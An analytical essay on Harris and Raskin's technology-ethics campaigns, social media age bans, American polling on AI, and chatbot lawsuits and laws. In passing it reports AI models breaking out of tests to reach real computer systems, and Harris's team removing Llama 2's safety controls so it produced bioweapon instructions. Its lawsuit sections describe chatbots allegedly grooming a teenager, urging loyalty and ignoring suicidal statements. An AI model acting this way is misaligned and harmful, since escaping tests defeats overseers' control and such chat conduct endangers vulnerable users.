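Raskin is right that people once thought it was too late to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer as saying so in 1962, although Oppenheimer made the remark around 1965. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. This is a good reason not to call a race inevitable, but diplomats negotiated the treaty 15 years before the film *The Day After* aired.

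Harris used a better example when he compared releasing AI to the public with testing nuclear weapons above ground. In the 1950s, tests spread radioactive fallout, and parents learned that strontium-90 from the fallout was collecting in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned atmospheric tests in 1963, after years of protest and a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. People could see how the danger reached their own families, and each government could detect an atmospheric test from far away.

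The two superpowers then moved their tests underground and ran more of them than before. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout but did not stop the arms race. Harris and Raskin's 2023 request, to slow the public release of AI but continue the research, could have had the same result.

### From a slide deck to a ban

Pressure on social media worked slowly at first, then quickly. Harris sent his slides around Google in 2013, and *The Social Dilemma* appeared in 2020. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. By then, no country had barred children under 16 from the main platforms.

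In March 2024 Jonathan Haidt, who had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. The wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read it and told him to do something. He asked a former chief justice to draft a state law. Newspapers and a radio presenter were campaigning for a limit at the same time, and a YouGov poll found that 77% of Australians supported one. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took up the idea nationally.

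Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. The committee that examined it gave the public one day to comment. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Companies can face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch many videos without logging in.

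Several other governments soon moved in the same direction:

| Country | Step | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Parties agreed on a limit in November 2025, with parents able to give permission from 13 | 15 |
| Malaysia | The government announced a ban in November 2025 | 16 |
| France | The National Assembly voted for a ban in January 2026 | 15 |
| Spain | The prime minister announced a ban in February 2026 | 16 |
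| Indonesia | The government began to restrict access to high-risk platforms in March 2026 | 16 |

Raskin says "all it took was one country to take a stand". This is mostly fair. France had already passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for children under 15, but it never took effect because it conflicted with European Union law. Australia showed politicians elsewhere that a government could put a limit into force against the companies' wishes, which a film could not have shown them.

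In mid-2026 Raskin claimed that 25% of the world's people live "in a country where they protect their kids". He named Indonesia, India, France, Australia, Denmark and Spain, "and others". These six countries have about 1.9 billion people, or 23% of the world's population, so his arithmetic is roughly right. But without India, which has about three quarters of those people, the share falls to about 5%.

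Raskin also counted countries as protected when they were only "saying they will ban it". India's 2023 data protection law requires companies to get a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone under 18, which is not a ban. Australia and Indonesia, which had both begun to apply their limits when he spoke, have about 4% of the world's population.

### Meta in court

American campaigners made more progress in court. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. So lawyers argued that the products were badly designed, with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that kept children using them. Harris and Raskin had distinguished between design and content in the same way for years, but families began suing in large numbers only after Haugen leaked the documents.

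The first two big verdicts came within a day of each other in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

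Raskin testified in the New Mexico case, in which the state accused Meta of knowingly using addictive technology to steer children towards harmful content, according to Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan. He is credited with infinite scroll, so he was an obvious witness on addictive technology. But the state also had Meta's own documents, and investigators had posed as children online to see what would happen, so it is unclear from the verdict how much his testimony mattered.

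Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, so the New Mexico penalty equals about 16 hours of its revenue. The number of claims is a larger threat. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media* (2026) reported that by September 2026 social media companies were paying huge sums and faced thousands of lawsuits. Courts can also order a company to change its product, which could cost more than a fine.

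### How much harm, and do the bans work?

The verdicts do not settle whether social media has made young people in general unhappier. The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one woman. In New Mexico, the state had to show that Meta had misled people, not that Instagram causes depression.

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents in general. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

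Experiments do find some harm, at least in adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of people. Suppose social media lowered the well-being of one teenager in 20 by half a standard deviation and did not affect the others. The average effect would be only 0.025 standard deviations, which most studies would miss, but in a country with two million teenagers, 100,000 would be harmed.

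Studies of people who quit social media on their own may also miss the main benefit of a ban. A teenager who quits Instagram loses touch with friends who are still there, but if the whole class quits, nobody is left out. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students would want about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would pay about $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. This is some of the best evidence for Harris and Raskin's claim that people can be stuck in a race they would rather leave together.

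Australia offers the first large test. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts belonging to children under 16. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts. The figure shows that the companies acted, but not how many children opened new accounts or moved to other services. It also doesn't measure effects on their sleep, friendships or mental health, which will take years to assess. Australia has shown that a country can pass such a law, and other governments are copying it without knowing whether it helps.

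### What did the work?

| Change | What probably did most of the work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Two leaders who both wanted an agreement | Four years from Reagan's viewing of the film |
| Australia's law, 2024 | A persuaded premier, a press campaign and a popular proposal | Eight months from Haidt's book, nearly 12 years from Harris's slides |
| Limits in other countries, from 2025 | Australia's example, on top of existing concern | About a year from Australia's law to the first steps |
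| Verdicts against Meta, 2026 | Leaked documents and lawsuits over design | Four and a half years from Haugen's leak |

Public support alone was not enough in any of these cases. Most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze in 1982 but did not get one. Australians got their social media ban when a leader took up a specific proposal that most of them already liked. Malinauskas is a better example than Reagan of what Harris and Raskin hope to achieve by briefing influential people, because he acted soon after hearing the argument and did not need an opponent's consent.

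Australia could protect its own children from social media even if no other country followed, so its example spread easily, and a law on companion chatbots could spread in the same way. Reagan, by contrast, needed the Soviet Union to give up its missiles too and let inspectors check. America and China would need a similar agreement to slow AI development. Reagan's treaty came four years after he had supposedly changed his mind, and Harris and Raskin think there may be only one or two years left.

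## Have the warnings changed public opinion about AI?

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, but it barely changed public opinion in polls. Harris and Raskin hoped that *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* would have a larger effect. Americans are much more worried about AI than they were in 2022, but in the best-known series of surveys, most of the increase came in the first half of 2023, three years before the film.

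### The film and the movement

*The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father when he began work, and wondered what kind of world his children would inherit, according to Democracy Now!. He interviewed researchers, critics and the heads of AI companies, and found that they had similar fears. He told the programme in October that he was "really scared".

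*The AI Doc* now streams on Peacock, which had a little over 40 million subscribers at the end of 2025. Even if every subscriber had watched it, that would only have been about the number of households that watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first four weeks on Netflix. To move a national poll by one point, the film would have to change the minds of 2.7 million of the about 270 million adults in the United States, and most polls could not detect a change that small.

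Some of the Human Movement's seven principles would be much easier to turn into law than others. One is that companies must not design AI to mimic humanity, which could become a law on companion chatbots. Another is that AI should not automate away meaningful work, but a government would first have to decide which work is meaningful. The allies listed on the Center for Humane Technology's page for the film include Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish foreign policy institute; and a group of Buddhists.

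Harris took the same message to different audiences. Within four weeks in September and October, he appeared on the celebrity news show TMZ Live, a Fox News podcast and the left-wing Democracy Now!. If he persuaded both conservatives and liberals, polls should show worry rising in both groups.

### What the polls show

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

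| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and has changed little since. *The AI Doc* came out three months before the last survey, which found concern two points higher than a year earlier, a rise within the margin of error.

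The wording of Pew's question has changed slightly since 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, notes that the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a definition. The definition's examples, recognising speech and pictures, sound harmless, so the change of wording may explain part of the rise since 2021.

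The answers also show the balance between concern and excitement, not how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

Roser compared five surveys from 2026 that used randomly recruited samples, and all five found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. Wording affected the size of the gap. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while a March Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In October, Ipsos found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

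Worry about the extreme risks that Harris and Raskin talk about has changed more recently, but only in part of the population. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and 2026:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its panel. Roser leaves out such surveys because he considers the method unreliable. This problem matters less for a trend than for a single figure, as long as the same sort of people sign up each time.

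These figures don't fit well with the idea that Harris's appearances persuaded people across the political spectrum. The change of president may explain them better. In 2023 neither party had a clear position on the dangers of AI. By 2026 Donald Trump was opposing any slowdown, and voters often adopt the views of politicians they support and reject those of politicians they dislike. Pew's surveys also fit this explanation, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021, but Democrats are now more worried, by 56% to 49%. Harris may still have had some effect on conservatives, if their worry would otherwise have fallen under Trump.

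### What happened in 2023?

The sharp rise in Pew's figures happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when Harris and Raskin gave *The AI Dilemma* and published their Times essay with Harari. But other events in those months may also have contributed. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood writers also went on strike that month, partly over AI.

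Pew found that concern rose from 31% to 47% even among people who said they had heard a lot about AI. They were probably reacting to what they were hearing, and warnings were a large part of it, so it is reasonable to think that warnings in general raised concern in 2023. The polls do not record whose warnings people had heard, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Harris and Raskin.

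### The summer and autumn of 2026

In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government for tools to slow AI development. The website lists 1,171 signatories, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Clark, in *Import AI 467*, put the number at about 1,337. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for senior people to sign.

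John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that resembles Harris's argument. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". "Common knowledge" is a standard term in game theory, so his use of it isn't evidence that Harris influenced him. But his comment does show that someone near the top of an AI company was trying to do what Harris recommends.

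OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. The next day, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* came out that Sunday.

On 8 September, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Hours later, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

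The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That is as many as watched *The Day After*, though reading a post takes seconds and the film lasted about two hours. (Social media companies also tend to count views, and one person can account for several.)

Politicians responded at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei then called for a collective effort to slow down. Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) reported that the debate in Congress had revived after arguments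 about data centres had overshadowed it. Trump and members of his administration questioned why the warnings had come less than two months before the midterm elections.

Harris was asked on TMZ Live why anyone should believe chief executives who had suddenly become afraid. He answered that new evidence and tests had frightened them and their scientists, according to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026). By his own account, then, the insiders changed their minds because of what their models did, not because of his campaign. He wanted public pressure to bring rivals who hate losing to one another to an agreement.

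Most of the public seems to have already thought AI was developing too fast before Coxon's warning in September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September for AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Mitchell (2026), in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, reports that 63% thought it was developing too fast in a Pew study published in June, though the questions may have differed slightly.

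It may still have made them more alarmed about what AI could do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. At the end of the month, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, though someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they think very unlikely.

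### What else could have worried people?

People had many reasons to worry about AI without seeing a film, including its growing use. Mitchell reports from Pew's figures that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future. But Pew's measure of concern did not rise between 2024 and 2026, while use grew by about half, so using a chatbot does not seem to make people much more or less worried. Other differences between wealthy and poor countries may explain the Gallup result, such as how many people do office work that AI might take over.

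Concern about jobs is a stronger candidate for explaining public opinion. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job. His worry did not depend on Harris's argument about the race between AI companies, because he could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

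Data centres are another cause of hostility to AI. They use land, water and a great deal of electricity, and many people blame them for higher bills. Most Americans oppose building more of them, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). This opposition probably helps explain the general dislike of AI in 2026, but not the worry about human survival.

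Security incidents are the most likely rival explanation for that worry. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of tests and gained access to real computer systems. Unlike a documentary's warnings, these announcements came from companies with strong commercial reasons to play the incidents down. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI ability.

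Americans are also "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about a future AI threatening humanity, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is closer to the scams, propaganda and hacking that Harris and Raskin mainly talked about in 2023 than to Raskin's 2026 warning about an "invasive species".

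Warnings, including Harris and Raskin's, therefore probably contributed to the rise in concern in 2023. The greater fear of catastrophe in 2026 probably had more to do with party politics and with what AI systems and their makers did that year. The polls can't establish either conclusion, because there is no group of Americans who missed these events to compare with the rest.

### Can a word change minds?

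Experiments avoid that problem because researchers choose at random who reads which message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophe. So warnings can raise concern, at least briefly, when researchers ask people to read them.

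Harris and Raskin also think that the right image helps people see clearly, but the evidence that metaphors affect people's thinking is weaker. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave nearly 500 people a short report about an imaginary city that described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". About 71% of those who read "beast" proposed more policing and punishment, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect from the metaphor in follow-up experiments in 2014.

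Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months for *From Tools to Thieves* (2025). They sorted them into 20 common types and used a language model to estimate how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. On average, Americans described AI as warm and competent, and over the year their descriptions became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The metaphor someone chose also helped predict whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it.

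This is nearly the opposite of how Harris and Raskin want people to picture AI. It also fits the polls, because people can like the chatbot that helps them with a letter and still dread what the industry will do next. Millions of people experience AI each day as a polite assistant that writes good English, and a campaigner who calls it an alien has to overcome that experience.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test the word "alien", and Cheng and colleagues did not assign metaphors to people, so neither study can settle whether Harris and Raskin chose well. The experiment would be simple. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same passage about AI, calling it "an alien intelligence" in one version and "an untested product" in another, and ask every reader which laws they support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points around 50%, they would need about

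2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400

people for each version. They should also ask what readers plan to do, and contact them again a month later. "Alien" might frighten people more and still be the worse choice, if it made them feel that nothing could be done.

### Concern is not the same as priority

In the AP-NORC poll, large majorities of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but respondents didn't have to rank that against other concerns, such as food prices. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 only about 1% mentioned technology of any kind. That figure may have risen since the incidents and resignations of 2026.

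Support for particular policies is broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans are optimistic about what AI can do for science and want to slow it but not stop it, which is close to what Harris and Raskin asked for in 2023. The public seems less persuaded than the White House by the argument about competing with China. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called that competition a high priority for AI policy, compared with eight in ten for human control.

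It is less clear how people could vote on the basis of these views. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two thirds disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Worried voters who see no difference between the parties on AI will choose between them for other reasons.

People have not stopped using AI. According to Mitchell's account of the Pew study, only 16% expect it to have a positive effect on society, yet three times as many use chatbots.

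Concern about AI has turned into action most clearly in the opposition to data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as a prominent subject in major political races before the midterms. A data centre is built in a particular place and usually needs planning permission, so its neighbours know which official to call and when the vote will take place. People who leave *The AI Doc* frightened of a model in training at OpenAI have no equivalent official to call and no scheduled vote.

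## What has the technology-ethics movement changed in AI law and policy?

American states began to pass laws on chatbots and advanced AI in 2025, and campaigners claim some of the credit. Almost every law follows a speech, hearing or film that called for one, so judging this claim requires a standard of evidence beyond timing.

A contribution is documented if records, preferably not the campaigners' own, show that they drafted a bill, testified about it or worked on a court case. It is plausible if campaigners reached the decision-makers, who then did roughly what the campaigners wanted, but others were asking for the same thing. If the only link is that a law came after a campaign, that may be a coincidence.

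The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025 and that this "directly reflects" a change in public debate caused by cases such as one the Center worked on. The bills and the Center's work are both real, but to justify "directly", the Center would need statements from legislators that the case prompted their bills.

### Meetings with leaders

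Raskin signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, but no laboratory stopped. The letter did have a traceable effect in Brussels, where members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply in April. They shared some of the letter's concerns and promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI, and such rules later became part of the Act. Raskin was one of more than a thousand early signatories, so his share of the credit is small.

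On 20 June 2023, President Joe Biden met a small group of AI specialists in San Francisco. They included Harris, Jim Steyer of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition. Four months later, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

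Harris plausibly helped keep Biden interested in AI, but the order's contents show little sign of his influence. He and Raskin had asked in March for slower deployment, customer checks, liability and proof of safety. The order did not slow deployment, impose liability or require proof of safety. It proposed customer checks only for foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies, and Donald Trump had ordered similar checks in January 2021.

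Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Biden watched at Camp David, had also added to the president's worries. The story closely resembles the one about Reagan and *The Day After*, and it calls for the same caution about the film's influence, because Biden was already concerned about AI.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without Congress.

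Harris also took part in the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023. According to the Washington Post, he said his team had spent $800 removing the safety controls from Llama 2, Meta's free model, and that the model then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such instructions online. When Senator Chuck Schumer asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. Harris's testimony did not lead to a law.

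The Center for Humane Technology's list of its press coverage includes reports on the pause letter, Biden's meeting, the week of the Senate forum, and an executive order on AI by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The list is good evidence that journalists wanted the Center's views, but not that any official followed them.

The effect of the Center's contacts with the Vatican is harder to assess. Pope Leo XIV had finished writing his 2026 encyclical on AI by the time Harris visited, though earlier conversations might have influenced it. But two days after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that AI was one reason he had chosen his name, since Leo XIII had written about workers in the industrial revolution. The Vatican had also published a long document on AI that January. It clearly did not need Harris or Raskin to interest it in the subject, and neither man has pointed to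 a passage in the encyclical that came from them.

There is even less evidence that Raskin's talk at the United Nations affected policy. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but an advisory body to the Secretary-General had proposed one the year before. Without a record of the Center's involvement, the timing alone does not show that the talk influenced the decision.

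### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Center made its best-documented contribution in a Florida court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become dependent on Character.AI, a service where people talk to companion chatbots that play characters, including one from *Game of Thrones*. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, alleges that chatbots sent him romantic messages and that one urged him to stay "loyal" to it. It also alleges that the service had no meaningful safeguard when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

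Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates the start of the lawsuit to 23 October 2024. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Garcia later said she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide (Garcia, 2025).

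In a press release about the suit, Tech Justice Law Project named the Center as an expert consultant, so the Center is not the only source for its role. The Center says it researched Character.AI's design, taught the lawyers how the technology worked, and helped develop the argument that competition between AI companies had led to a dangerous product. It also helped with publicity.

Garcia's lawyers treated the chatbot as a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the claims that lawyers usually make in such cases:

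- Design defect: the product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous in normal use.
- Failure to warn: the developer knew about a danger and did not tell users or parents.
- Negligence: the harm was foreseeable and the company did not take enough care.
- Deceptive practices: the company marketed the product as suitable for children while hiding the risks.

In the first two, the family relies on strict liability, as in Harris and Raskin's supermarket example, so it can win without proving that the company was careless. A jury could find, for instance, that an app was defective because it did not check users' ages or stop conversations about suicide.

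Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech. American courts have usually rejected suits by families against the makers of a film, song or game that they blamed for a death.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

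Google also stayed in the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that Conway let Garcia sue Google as a component maker because the complaint alleged that it had supplied technology and essential infrastructure. Google denied any role, and a spokesman quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* said that Google was unrelated to Character.AI and had never designed or managed its models.

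The free-speech group FIRE criticised the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calling the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". Conway's distinction between design and ideas is certainly thin in a chatbot. Garcia's lawyers complained that Character.AI seemed human, and it seemed human mainly because of what it wrote. Even so, a chatbot differs from the films, songs and games that courts have protected. A song does not change when a listener mentions suicide, but a developer can program a chatbot to respond differently. Some of the design choices in the complaint, such as the lack of age checks, are also not speech.

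In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, no appeals court considered the question about speech, and other judges are free to disagree with Conway. The Center writes that the case has "paved the way" for AI to count as a product, which is fair if it means that lawyers now have a useful ruling to cite.

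The suit probably had a faster effect on the company. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about 13 months after Garcia sued. When it announced the change, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, many of which the lawsuits had prompted.

### The suits that followed

More families sued Character.AI in Texas, Colorado and elsewhere. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion chatbot. According to Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, they alleged that ChatGPT had presented itself as his "only confidant" and displaced his family and friends. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and faced seven more suits in November.

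Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reported in March 2026 that a father had sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Axios suggested that judges might set safety standards case by case. That could happen only if companies let cases go to judgment. When they settle, as Character.AI and Google did, they compensate families but leave the law unclear.

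The Center plausibly contributed to this wave of lawsuits. It helped bring the case that gave other lawyers a model, but those lawyers could have borrowed the product-design argument from the suits against social media companies.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Garcia campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which passed less than a year after she sued. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reported that the state Senate had approved a version by 28 votes to 4. That version would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users' engagement. Legislators then weakened it by removing a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines do to keep people playing. The ban was the part of the bill closest to what Harris has been saying about apps since 2013.

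Newsom signed the law on 13 October 2025. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and it must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

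Campaigners made a documented contribution to California's law, but Common Sense Media, one of the largest child-safety groups, withdrew its support because it thought the amendments had made the bill too weak. It preferred another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things like self-harm. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed the other bill.

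New York's 2025 budget required AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, and Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* counts this among its side's successes. In June 2026, the state's legislature passed a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that each violation would carry a fine of up to $25,000.

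By August 2026, legislators around the country had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that many of the bills copy age checks and blanket bans that did not work for social media. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

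The number of bills exaggerates the movement's success, because companies help to write some of them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar bills in several states and described a loophole in Hawaii's. That bill's rules on disclosure to minors would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, so a company that merely suspected a user was 13 would have a reason not to find out.

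Campaigners also write model bills. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy group EPIC, starts from the principle that chatbots are "products, not people" and compares them to a charger that starts a fire. The bill puts the legal theory of the Garcia case into a form that any state could adopt.

### Bills in Congress

On 16 September 2025, Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee led by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin. Thirteen days later, the two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act. The parents' contribution is documented, but the senators may have planned the bill before the hearing.

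| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | Let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and require age checks | Introduced October 2025 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis, Schiff | Set federal child-safety rules for chatbot companies | Introduced June 2026 |
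| Companion chatbot bill | Kim, Husted | Require parental safeguards; ban romantic interactions with children | Introduced July 2026 |

Details of the two later bills come from Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). All four bills have sponsors from both parties.

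The House passed its own package on children's online safety on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four other proposals, some covering chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president. If a bill is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it without Husted, who lost his seat in November.

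### Who gets to write the rules?

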